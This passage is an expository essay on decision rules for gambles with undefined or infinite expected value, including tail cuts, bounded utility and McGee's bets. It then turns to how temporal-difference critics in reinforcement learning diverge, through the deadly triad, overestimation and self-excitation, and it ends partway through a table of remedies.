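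An agent could avoid this by rejecting dominated options before applying the threshold. Monton favours adding a dominance rule. But if one of the other tickets also pays a penny less, neither lottery dominates, and the agent again prefers the original.

A better repair is to cut the tails of the whole distribution. This is Wilkinson's way of calculating a principal value, except that the probability removed from each end stays at 1/1,000 instead of shrinking to zero. If two options tie after the cut, the agent compares their full expected values. In the lottery example, the cut removes the larger prize along with some of the prizes of 10, so the two lotteries tie. The agent then chooses the improved lottery because its full expected value is higher.

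Cutting the tails also answers the objection about splitting outcomes, because rolling an irrelevant die doesn't change the probability in each tail. Pruss's game loses its ten best and ten worst outcomes and is still worth 4,998.50. St Petersburg is worth about 10. This is slightly more than dropping single outcomes gives, because that method removes everything from toss 10 onwards, which has a total probability of nearly 2 in 1,000.

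The remaining difficulty arises when one choice is part of a larger gamble. Suppose an agent will get 1 with probability 0.9985. Otherwise, she must choose between getting nothing and a coin flip that wins 1 on heads and loses a million on tails. If she plans to take nothing, the cut removes only part of the 0.0015 chance of getting nothing, so her prospect is worth 0.9995. If she plans to take the flip, the cut removes the entire 0.00075 chance of losing a million, so her prospect is worth 1. She therefore plans to take the flip, and would do so however large the loss.

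If the choice arises, she will refuse the flip, since a 1/2 chance of losing a million is too large to ignore. Knowing this, she would pay a small amount in advance to commit herself to accepting it. This looks worse than Lin's trouble with her St Petersburg tickets, because it involves only three possible payoffs and no infinite expectations. She could instead resolve to stick to her plan without paying, but then she would flip the coin when she could walk away.

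### A permanent cut or a limit

The cuts so far have permanently excluded whatever lies beyond them. A cut can also be a temporary step in a calculation, which one then relaxes to see how the answer changes. Principal value works this way. Hájek and Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat the St Petersburg game as the limit of games that stop after 10 tosses, 11 tosses and so on. Like Lin, they take the value of each shorter game as a lower bound, so on their view the price of 9 that a permanent cut gives is an underestimate.

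For Pasadena, stopping after an odd toss gives a higher value than stopping after an even one, because odd tosses bring gains.

| Last toss (odd) | Value | Last toss (even) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.746 | 10 | 0.646 |
| 99 | 0.698 | 100 | 0.688 |
| 999 | 0.6936 | 1,000 | 0.6926 |

The values converge to ln 2 as the threshold shrinks, so the choice of threshold matters only if the agent keeps it fixed. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the agent counts outcomes of up to nine tosses and would pay 0.70 to play, but with a threshold of 1 in 2,000 it also counts the tenth toss and would refuse that price.

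Different ways of capping payoffs can give different values, even as the caps rise without limit. If the caps on gains and losses are equal, the value approaches ln 2. It also approaches ln 2 if the cap on gains is always 1,000 times the cap on losses. Payoffs roughly double with each toss, so the higher cap admits only about ten more tosses, and their contribution shrinks to zero. But if the cap on gains is the square of the cap on losses, it admits about twice as many tosses. The calculation then includes about two gains for every loss, so the value approaches 1.5 ln 2.

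Anyone who uses caps as a step towards a limit therefore has to defend treating gains and losses alike. This matters even more for the Agnesi game, where the limit changes if one cut-off is twice as far out as the other.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The table shows permanent cuts. The caps apply equally to gains and losses. In case A, the number is the highest price at which the St Petersburg gamble is worth buying.

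| Case | Drop outcomes below 1 in 1,000 | Cap payoffs at ±2⁴⁰ | Stop after 40 tosses | Cut 1/1,000 from each tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 41 | 40 | about 10 |
| B | Petrograd | Petrograd | Petrograd | Petrograd |
| C | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| D | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| E | Pasadena | Pasadena | Pasadena | Pasadena |
| F | silent | equally good | not applicable | equally good |

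Permanent cuts settle case B, which weak expectation and principal value could not, because they give both games finite values and Petrograd's is higher by almost exactly 1. They also work for the variant of Altadena that pays one unit less than Pasadena on toss 30. Dropping outcomes with probabilities below 1 in 1,000 removes that toss, and under the other cuts the variant's value is still well above Pasadena's.

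The verdict in case E depends less on where the game is cut off than the price of the Pasadena game does, because stopping after any number of tosses leaves a value of at least 0.5. In case F, every exact payoff of the Agnesi game has probability zero, so an agent who ignores each outcome that is improbable on its own has nothing left to evaluate.

Case A is the only one of the six cases where changing the threshold can reverse the choice. If the fixed sum is 15, an agent using Buffon's threshold takes the money, and an agent using Condorcet's plays the game.

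## Whether real decisions have undefined expectations

Perhaps none of this matters in practice, because nobody will ever play these games. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying about how much they can pay. Time is also limited. If each toss takes a second, a player can make about 3.2 billion tosses in 100 years. Each toss adds 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth about 3.2 billion, which is finite but hardly more reasonable than an infinite value.

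The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. The bank always owes a finite sum, which it could raise after the game ends, and a central bank could create the money. Jeffrey answered that this would cause inflation, but the payoffs needn't be money. They could be days in heaven, or pleasures from a machine that can produce any experience. The time between tosses could also start at half an hour and halve after each toss, so that infinitely many tosses fit into an hour, though no physical coin could do this. These replies establish that such a game is conceivable, but they don't establish that anyone should expect one.

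### Why a tiny chance is enough

An agent who thinks these games are very unlikely still has the problem. Hájek and Smithson pointed out in 2012 that any positive chance of playing the St Petersburg game, however small, gives an option infinite expected value.

Undefined expectations spread in the same way. Suppose an option offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing Pasadena and otherwise a sure 10. The Pasadena gains contribute (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …)/10¹² to the expected value, which is still infinite, and the losses contribute an infinite negative amount. No other outcome in the mixture can make the expectation defined, because it can only add to the gains or to the losses. If every option carries some chance of playing Pasadena, ranking by expected value alone never favours one option over another.

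Contagion does less damage to some of the other rules. The weak expectation of this option, for example, is just under 10.

One could avoid contagion by giving the games a probability of exactly zero. Wilkinson considers the objection that this would be overconfident, because we know so little about the far future, but doesn't find it conclusive. On some theories of evidence, an agent's evidence includes everything she knows, and she may know that the game would break a law of physics. People will also play only finitely many of the infinitely many possible games, so perhaps she can know that nobody will play the Pasadena game. This second argument is less convincing, because she would have to rule out every game with an undefined expectation, not just Pasadena.

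Wilkinson's other reason for doubt seems stronger. Even if it is overconfident to rule out any particular outcome, an agent need not take every probability distribution over outcomes seriously. For example, she could give a payoff of 2ⁿ the probability 2/3ⁿ for every positive integer n. Every such payoff is then possible, but the expected value is only 4.

### The value of the future

Wilkinson therefore offers a second argument, about the total moral value of the future. It assumes that a life counts equally no matter when someone lives it, and that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all its lives.

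The model starts at a time so distant that our evidence supports no specific predictions about what happens afterwards. Humanity has some chance of surviving until then, and life may have spread into separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry these clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach another. Each year, every cluster has a fixed chance of founding a new one and a fixed, equal or lower chance of dying out.

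Suppose the two chances are equal and there is one cluster at the start. The expected number of clusters then stays at 1 forever. Life is certain to die out eventually, but the rare histories in which it lasts a long time also contain many clusters. Summing the expected number over all future years gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St Petersburg game, although the actual total is always finite. Wilkinson then supposes that life in these clusters is equally likely to be good or bad on average. The expected gains and expected losses are then both infinite, so the overall expected value is undefined.

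The exact distribution is complicated, so he replaces it with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game. Its density is

p(v) = a/(b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. For large x, the chance that the payoff exceeds x in size is about 4a/√x. Making x 100 times larger therefore makes the chance only 10 times smaller. In the Agnesi game, it becomes 100 times smaller.

Wilkinson answers most objections by appealing to contagion. The model doesn't have to be likely, because even a small probability that it is true leaves the overall expectation undefined. We don't know that clusters can't multiply forever, or that a disaster could destroy them all at once. Exactly equal chances of good and bad futures are also implausible, so he allows a skewed version of the game in which the gains and losses still both have infinite sums.

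The model needs a finer balance than Wilkinson suggests. In the exact formula, the tails fall off exponentially unless clusters are founded and die out at equal rates. If clusters die out faster than they appear, the expected value is finite. If they appear faster, they may multiply forever and the total value could be infinite, a possibility he sets aside. Exact equality looks like a coincidence to which an agent could assign probability zero.

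However, uncertainty about the rates brings the problem back. If the dying rate exceeds the founding rate by d per year, the expected total is 1/d cluster-years, which is 100 if d is 0.01 and 10,000 if d is 0.0001. If an agent spreads her credence evenly over all values of d between 0 and 0.01, her expected total is infinite, because the average of 1/d over that range is infinite. So the argument works for anyone who thinks the rates could be arbitrarily close to equal and could stay that way forever. That is still a lot to assume, but it is harder to rule out than a stranger offering a coin game.

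### Which rules can rank these futures

Wilkinson tests several extensions of expected value on five simplified choices. The sorted-differences column shows the version of relative expectation that pairs payoffs by rank, without a cut-off.

| Choice | Sorted differences | Weak expectation | Invariant value, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals, with the same effect on the future | equally good | silent | equally good |
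| Save a child now or do nothing | save the child | silent | save the child |
| Campaign to make future lives more likely to be good, or don't | campaign | silent | campaign |
| Reduce the risk of extinction or do nothing | silent | silent | depends on whether the future is more likely to be good or bad |
| Several of these changes at once | silent in many versions | silent | gives a ranking |

Weak expectation doesn't even rank two identical cereals as equally good. In the Agnesi game, the average of many plays is as spread out as a single play, and in the Aquila game, the average of N plays is about N times as spread out.

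The last column shows Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, which is his method of cutting a probability ε from each tail and letting ε shrink to zero. By symmetry, the Aquila game is worth 0. The skewed version has an infinite value, so the extended theory compares two options directly. If X*(t) and Y*(t) are their payoffs at position t when sorted from worst to best, X is at least as good as Y if

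lim ∫ (X*(t) − Y*(t)) dt ≥ 0 as ε → 0, with t running from ε to 1 − ε.

This assumes that cutting equal probabilities from both ends is the right way to take the limit. Wilkinson defends it as the only way of moving outward through the sorted payoffs that always values a symmetric gamble at its centre. But cutting by payoff size also gives the Aquila game a value of zero, and the two methods can give different values to skewed games.

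Suppose a survival project would give humanity a 0.9 chance of surviving, followed by a 0.55 chance of a good future and a 0.45 chance of a bad one. An improvement project would give a 0.5 chance of surviving, followed by chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The overall chances are:

| Project | Good future | Bad future | Difference | Difference of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
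| Improvement | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Ord counts payoffs up to a certain size and lets that size grow. The totals then grow in proportion to the difference in chances, so the improvement project ranks higher. If the cutoff is set by probability instead of size, the survival project ranks higher, because the payoff just inside the cutoff is proportional to the square of the chance of reaching that tail, and the totals therefore grow in proportion to the difference between the squares. It is hard to see what fact about the two projects could settle which method is right.

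Wilkinson also accepts that the extended theory violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which is better. Suppose there is only a 0.1 chance that the agent will have to choose between the two projects, and otherwise humanity has a 0.5 chance each of a good future and a bad one. The differences of squares for the whole prospect are then 0.0089 with the survival project and 0.0095 with the improvement project. An agent who plans ahead therefore favours improvement, but she will favour survival if the choice arises. Wilkinson replies that any theory that satisfies Independence must violate some other very plausible condition.

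On Wilkinson's theory, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, the slightest increase in the chance of survival outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. If the future is more likely to be bad, the same increase is worse than any finite harm. Raising the chance of a good future from 0.4999 to 0.5001 therefore changes preventing extinction from infinitely bad to infinitely good. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value implies this, and concedes that other models of the future may produce distributions that even his theory can't rank.

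### Beliefs that keep expectations finite

In 2007, Peter de Blanc proved a more general result that doesn't depend on cosmology. It applies to agents with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to those with shorter programs. If such an agent's value function is computable, its expected values converge only if the function is bounded.

A program can search through possible outcomes until it finds one worth at least 2ⁿ and then produce it. Such programs differ only in n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to write. Each program's prior probability is therefore at least c/n² for some constant c, so it contributes at least c · 2ⁿ/n² to the expected value. This bound is about c · 10²⁶ for n = 100, and it keeps growing with n. If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, similar programs contribute losses that grow in the same way, and the expectation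 is undefined.

A defender of unbounded value can reply that nobody has to use a universal prior. Value can be unbounded as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough to keep the average size of the payoff finite. It stays finite when the agent learns something that had probability q, because if the average size was m before, it is at most m/q afterward. It also stays finite when finitely many such prospects are mixed, though it may not when infinitely many are.

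Whether large payoffs are "unlikely enough" to keep an expectation finite depends on how much the agent values them. If a payoff of 2ⁿ has probability 2/3ⁿ for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the expected value is 4. But an agent who values the same outcomes at 4ⁿ gets an infinite expectation from the same probabilities. To avoid that, she would have to consider the best outcomes less likely just because she cares about them more.

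McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, argues that an agent's position as an observer can help put finite lower and upper bounds on the value of games like Pasadena. He assumes a limit on how much value can accrue in a given time, and some positive probability that the expected values of all possible gambles lie within a common bound. Given these assumptions, he shows that a rule from the physicist Brandon Carter yields such bounds, even if there is some chance that people run these games honestly.

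*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* sets out the rule that we judge a theory by how likely an observer would be, under that theory, to have the evidence we have. Under this rule, predicting more observers is not in itself a reason to favour a theory.

An example shows how this could limit the value of a gamble. Suppose gambles pay in extra years of life, and everyone lives one year before gambling. On one theory people live 9 more years on average, and on another they live 999. The year before the gamble is 1/10 of all years lived on the first theory and 1/1,000 on the second. If the theories start out equally credible, someone who finds herself in that year should consider the first theory 100 times as likely as the second. Her expected payoff is then (100 · 9 + 999)/101, or about 18.8 years. Replacing 999 with a million raises it only to about 19, because her credence in the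 second theory falls almost as fast as its payoff rises.

Some philosophers reject Carter's rule and favour theories that predict more observers, which cancels the discount and returns the expected payoff to 504 years in the original example. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* sides with Carter, partly because of a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom. If one theory predicted a trillion times as many observers as its rival, a philosopher who favours such theories would be almost certain of it before any scientist had tested either. The argument also depends on McCutcheon's assumption about time, so it doesn't apply to an agent who thinks a single moment could be arbitrarily good.

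### A ceiling on value

One can restrict value instead of beliefs. An agent might care less and less about additional value as payoffs become more extreme. Wilkinson illustrates this with the square root of the payoff's size, but in the Aquila game the square root produces tails like those of the Agnesi game, which has no mean. A cube root works for the Aquila game but would fail for a game with heavy enough tails. Only a bounded scale keeps the expectation finite in every game. A trained system with bounded, discounted rewards has such a scale by construction.

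Kenneth Arrow recommended a bound on utility because it avoids the St Petersburg paradox. A less circular argument uses the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent ranks B between A and C, the axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. For example, a 1/100 chance of 100 is as good as a sure 1. But if C is the St Petersburg game and A is nothing, any positive chance of playing is better than a sure 1 and a zero chance is worse, so no mixture is exactly as good as the sure 1. An agent who accepts the axiom therefore can't give any option infinite value. If outcomes could be arbitrarily good, outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on could be the prizes in a St Petersburg game, which would then have infinite value. So there must be a limit to how good outcomes can be.

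The final step assumes that the agent ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms among those that imply that utility is bounded. But if the axioms cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, an unbounded utility function satisfies them, because every such gamble has a finite expected value.

Leonard Savage's axioms cover infinite gambles. A commenter on *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* objects that the axioms require preferences over every mathematically possible way of assigning outcomes to states, even physically impossible ones. The author replies that "physically impossible" usually means very improbable, because we could be wrong about physics.

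### McGee's bets

Vann McGee gave another argument for a bound in 1999, using a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present a version in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, as in the St Petersburg game. Each row below shows what the bets pay if the first heads comes on the toss listed.

| First heads | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | All bets |
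|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 9 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 21 | −22 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | −46 | −1 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | −1 |
| Expected value | | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | |

Bet 1 also loses 1 if heads never comes. Every bet has a positive expected value, so an agent who considers them one at a time accepts them all and loses 1 however the coin lands. The order of adding again changes the total. Adding the expected values of the separate bets gives 2, while adding up each row first gives −1.

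As *Trust in Bayes* notes, the argument only requires stakes of every size, not an infinitely good outcome or value proportional to money. With a limit of 1,000 on gains and losses, the series would have to stop at bet 8, which wins 765. Taking those eight bets is a good deal, with an expected value of almost 2.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the sure loss shows anything wrong with unbounded value. An agent who chooses all her bets at once should judge the whole collection, and she can see that taking every bet loses 1. Taking any finite number of them is better, though no number is best. If the bets come one after another, she needs to commit herself to stopping. They attribute any loss she may suffer without that ability to her inability to bind herself rather than to her values.

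"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" makes its best reply to McGee's argument with a story in which value is bounded. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more is always better. If she decides about each piece separately, she takes them all and God expels her. The value of the apple and the harm of expulsion are both limited, so a ceiling on value wouldn't have saved her. The reply is strong because it shows that infinitely many choices can cause a sure loss by themselves.

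*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* is less favourable to commitment as a solution. It compares the problem to that of a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if the traveller is sure to pay afterwards. The ability to commit helps in both cases, so needing it isn't a decisive objection to unbounded value. But the paper describes commitments as messy and risky, and favours a bound as the cleaner solution.

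### What a ceiling changes

The axioms imply a ceiling on utility but don't determine how high it should be. Arntzenius and colleagues regard this requirement as an ad hoc restriction and a "craven line of retreat". They also think it excludes coherent preferences, such as preferring any chance of extra years of life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, provided the number of years is large enough.

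A ceiling also affects choices that have nothing to do with infinity. Suppose an agent values saving x million lives at x/(x + 1), which is always below 1. Saving a million lives for certain is worth 1/2. An even chance of saving ten million is worth about 0.45, so the agent prefers the certain million. It would prefer the certain million to an even chance of saving any number of lives. If the formula is x/(x + 1,000) instead, the ceiling is the same but the value approaches it much more slowly, and the agent prefers the even chance of ten million.

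The choice can also depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose the agent applies the original formula to all the happy lives in the world, and nine million such lives already exist elsewhere. Adding a million raises the value from 0.9 to about 0.909, a gain of about 0.009. Adding ten million raises it to 0.95, so an even chance of doing that gains 0.025 on average, and the agent now prefers the gamble. A defender could apply the formula only to the lives at stake in each choice, but then the agent would value saving two groups of people differently depending on whether it saved them in one decision or two.

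## How a learned value estimate diverges

A ceiling on value makes every expected value finite, but a learning system may still fail to find those values. Even when rewards are bounded and discounted, a critic can start with a small error and move further from the true value with every update.

### One update, step by step

The usual form of bootstrapping is temporal-difference learning. After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the critic learns from that transition as follows:

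1. Subtract the current estimate from the bootstrapping target to get the error, δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s).
2. Change each weight in the critic by a · δ times the rate at which v(s) changes with that weight, where a is a small step size.

This treats the target as a fixed number. But v(s′) depends on the critic's weights too, so changing them can also move the target.

The smallest example of the resulting trouble has two states and one weight, w. The critic values the first state at w and the second at 2w. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 would represent them exactly. Suppose the critic trains only on the transition from the first state to the second. The error is γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w, and v(s) rises by one unit for each unit of w, so each update multiplies w by

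1 + a(2γ − 1).

With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.098. If w starts at 10, training goes as follows:

| Updates so far | Estimate for first state | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10.98 | 21.74 | 10.76 |
| 2 | 12.06 | 23.87 | 11.81 |
| 100 | about 115,000 | about 227,000 | about 113,000 |

Each update raises the estimate towards the target but raises the target by almost twice as much. After 100 updates, the estimate has grown about 11,500-fold. A smaller step size only slows the growth, so with a = 0.01 the same increase takes about 960 updates. The estimate grows whenever γ is above 1/2, and if w starts out negative, it diverges towards minus infinity.

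If w is exactly zero, it stays there, but after even a slight error it moves further and further away. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar two-state example and calls the correct answer a repelling equilibrium.

### The deadly triad

Researchers call the combination of ingredients behind this failure the deadly triad:

- **Function approximation.** States share weights, so training on one state changes the estimates for others.
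- **Bootstrapping.** The target contains the critic's own estimate.
- **Off-policy data.** The training data contain transitions in different proportions from those that the policy under evaluation would produce.

In the two-state example, removing any one of them stops the growth. Without function approximation, the critic stores a separate number for each state, say 10 and 20. Training moves the first number towards 0.99 · 20 = 19.8 and no further. This estimate is still wrong, because the critic never trains on the second state.

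Without bootstrapping, the target is the return the agent received, which is zero. The error is −w, so each update shrinks w by 10%. After 100 updates, w has fallen from 10 to about 0.0003.

To remove the off-policy data, the critic must also train on what happens after the second state. Suppose the episode always ends there with a reward of zero. The target for the second state is then zero and the error is −2w. Since the state's estimate changes by 2 for each unit change in w, the update subtracts 4aw from w. One update on each transition multiplies w by 1.098 · 0.6, or about 0.66, so w shrinks toward zero with repeated updates. The first transition still inflates the second state's estimate, but the critic now corrects it by training on the outcome that follows.

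According to Murphy, these failures happen because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective. In ordinary training, a small enough step reduces the total error. In the two-state example, every step reduces the gap to the old target but increases the gap to the new one.

### Baird, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy

The best-known example of this kind, from Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995), has seven states and eight weights. In a common version, the critic estimates the values of the first six states as 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on, and the value of the seventh as w₇ + 2w₈. All rewards are zero. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the training data cover all seven states equally.

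Suppose that the estimates for the first six states all fall short of their target by e, and the critic updates every state once. Each of those six updates adds ae to the shared weight w₈ and 2ae to the state's own weight, so the six estimates rise by 10ae. The seventh state's estimate rises by 12ae, which raises the target for the other six by 11.88ae after discounting. The seventh state's own update lowers its estimate only slightly, because its target is 99% of its current estimate. The gap therefore widens, even though the critic has more weights than states and could represent the correct values exactly.

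van Hasselt and colleagues credit the two-state example to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. In the complete version, the second state usually leads back to itself and ends the episode with a small probability ε. Instead of taking small steps, one can choose the weight that best fits both states' targets in each round. This multiplies w by γ(6 − 4ε)/5, or about 1.18 if γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. Fitting the targets more carefully therefore doesn't help.

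Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that temporal-difference learning converges with probability 1 if the estimates are linear in the weights, the data come from the policy under evaluation, and the step sizes are suitable. The converged estimates may still be inaccurate. With one-step targets, their bound allows an error of up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the critic could achieve, or 100 times if γ = 0.99.

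That guarantee covers a fixed policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studied SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's current policy while that policy keeps changing. He proved that the weights may oscillate forever but can't diverge.

Neither result covers neural networks, which are not linear in their weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also describe a nonlinear critic that diverges on data from the policy being evaluated. They considered it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way. So although removing off-policy data stops the two-state example from diverging, it doesn't guarantee convergence in general.

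### Overestimation

Q-learning adds a second source of error. It trains Q towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q among the actions available in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. With ten actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves more generally that if the initial estimates are right on average, later estimates are never too low on average.

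Bootstrapping passes this bias back to earlier states. If every state offers the same two actions, with new noise each time, Q settles at 49.5, the solution of Q = 0.99 · (Q + 0.5), even though every action is worth 0. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a similar experiment, with zero-mean noise added to the estimates used in the targets. Q-learning settled above the true optimal values. A version of SARSA that averaged over the policy's actions, instead of taking the highest estimate, was hardly affected.

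An estimate of 49.5 is badly wrong but finite. Overestimation makes the estimates grow without limit only if the errors grow with them. For example, if the bias is always 2% of the current estimate, each round multiplies the estimate by 0.99 · 1.02, or about 1.01.

Earlier researchers had attributed overestimation to noise or to approximators that weren't flexible enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found that the deep Q-network substantially overestimated values in some Atari games, even though the games were deterministic and the agent used a flexible neural network. The deep Q-network also combines all three parts of the deadly triad, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It bootstraps, approximates values with a neural network, and learns from stored experience that may not match its current policy.

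The bias is most dangerous for actions that are missing from the data. An agent that can act has some protection, because it tries the actions it overrates and observes the rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates by acting. Suppose a dataset records a robot that only used gentle movements. The critic still estimates the value of a violent one by extrapolating. If that estimate is too high, it goes into the targets, and no record in the dataset directly corrects it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error, and notes that standard methods select actions by their estimated value without considering how accurate the estimate is.

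### How an estimate raises its own target

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains how these errors can compound in a neural network, a process called self-excitation. Because the network generalises, raising the estimate for a recorded action may also raise the estimate for the unrecorded action in the target. If the target rises faster than the recorded action's estimate, the error grows and the next update is larger.

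The strength of the link between two inputs x and y depends on how much they rely on the same weights. Let G(x, y) be the sum, over all weights, of the rate at which the estimate for x changes with that weight times the corresponding rate for y. A small training step on x then changes the estimate for x in proportion to G(x, x) and the estimate for y in proportion to G(x, y). If y supplies the target for x, the error grows when

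γG(x, y) − G(x, x) > 0.

In the two-state example, the rates are 1 and 2, so G(x, x) = 1 and G(x, y) = 2. The left side is 2γ − 1, the same quantity that determined whether w grew.

With a whole dataset, the comparison becomes a matrix:

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X).

Here X lists the recorded state-action pairs, and X* pairs each next state with the action that the critic rates highest there. A training step with a small step size a multiplies the list of errors by I + aA, where I is the identity matrix. If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors reinforces itself and the errors grow. Yue and colleagues call A's largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

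In a standard network, the link between the outputs at two inputs can strengthen as the inputs get further apart. In one two-layer network, a small change in the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Extreme actions therefore tend to get the highest estimates. In the paper's experiments, the actions that the critic rated highest moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there, so training kept moving the estimates for recorded actions towards targets based on extreme actions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, greatly weakens the links between distant inputs.

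### How fast the estimate grows

SEEM's sign predicts whether the estimate diverges, but the rate of growth also depends on the network and the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. In the two-state example, the estimate grows by the same factor at each step. In a deeper network, the links between inputs get stronger as the weights grow, so the estimate's growth speeds up under plain gradient descent. Adam, a more common optimiser, rescales its steps, so the overall size of the weights grows linearly. The estimate from a network with L layers then grows roughly as the number of training steps raised to the power L.

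| Critic and optimiser | Predicted growth after t updates |
|---|---|
| One shared weight, gradient descent | multiplies by a constant factor each update |
| Two layers, gradient descent | proportional to 1/(1 − ct), infinite at t = 1/c |
| Three layers, Adam | proportional to t³ |

Here c is a constant that depends on SEEM and the step size. The prediction for a two-layer network is easy to test because one divided by the estimate should fall in a straight line and reach zero at a definite time. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to updates 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a collapse at update 605. When they continued training, the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers at that point. With Adam and three layers, the estimates grew with the cube of the number of updates, so doubling the training time multiplied them by about eight.

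They also varied the discount factor, γ. Higher values gave a higher SEEM, as the formula for A implies, and the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. In a separate test, they kept only 1% or 10% of the transitions in standard robot datasets. Every offline method they tried then showed divergence, including methods designed to keep the agent close to the recorded actions or to make its estimates pessimistic. This supports the idea that gaps in the data cause much of the divergence.

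The theory assumes that the critic's preferred actions and the pattern of links between inputs eventually settle. Yue and colleagues observed this in every environment they tested but couldn't fully explain it. The theory also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most systems use to compute targets, and it doesn't cover agents that keep collecting new data, since new data can change the links.

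*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about such agents. In its runs, the logarithm of the estimate rose in a straight line at first and then more slowly, whereas a constant growth factor would have kept the line straight. On a simulated walking task, extending the early line predicted that runs would reach the level where the safeguard stopped them a median of 32,000 steps earlier than they did. The slowdown is more like the growth that SEEM predicts for Adam, though it doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible.

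### Acting on a false number

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 versions of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, a standard setting, with three runs of each. In 61% of the runs that used ordinary Q-learning, some estimate exceeded 100, the largest possible true value. Off-policy data and overestimation both contributed. Replaying transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the share of runs that exceeded 100 from 52% to 77%. Correcting for overestimation while still using the same network to compute the targets lowered it from 61% to 33%.

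But no estimate became infinite. Many rose above a million and later fell back below 100. The two-state example can behave the same way. If the critic values the states at w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and can adjust both w and u, the estimates first rise sharply and then return to zero. A fast-growing estimate may therefore recover, but the agent has to act on it in the meantime.

An agent with a diverging critic has a value estimate for every action, unlike an agent offered the Pasadena game. The true values are finite, but the estimates can be far from them. If the agent correctly values one action at 50 and wrongly values a worthless one at 115,000, it takes the worthless one.

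The agent can still choose well if the errors don't change how it ranks actions. Some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates of around 1,000, which suggests that the estimates were inflated for good and bad actions alike. In general, though, runs with impossible estimates scored worse. In one maze task that Yue and colleagues studied, an agent with only a weak incentive to imitate the recorded actions achieved a decent score at first, but its score fell to zero after its value estimates diverged.

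## How engineers stop value estimates from diverging

Engineers have many ways to stop a critic's estimates from growing without limit. Some improve the estimate without changing the agent's goal, while others change the goal so that very large values can't arise.

The two-state example, where the correct estimate is zero and the critic starts at 10, shows roughly what each remedy can do.

| Remedy | First state's estimate after 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
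|---|---|---|
| None | 115,000 | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| Clip rewards to between −1 and 1 | 115,000 | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| Use the smaller of two critics, starting at 10 and 12 | 115,000 | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| Compute targets from a copy refreshed every 100 updates | 19.8 | 9,300 |
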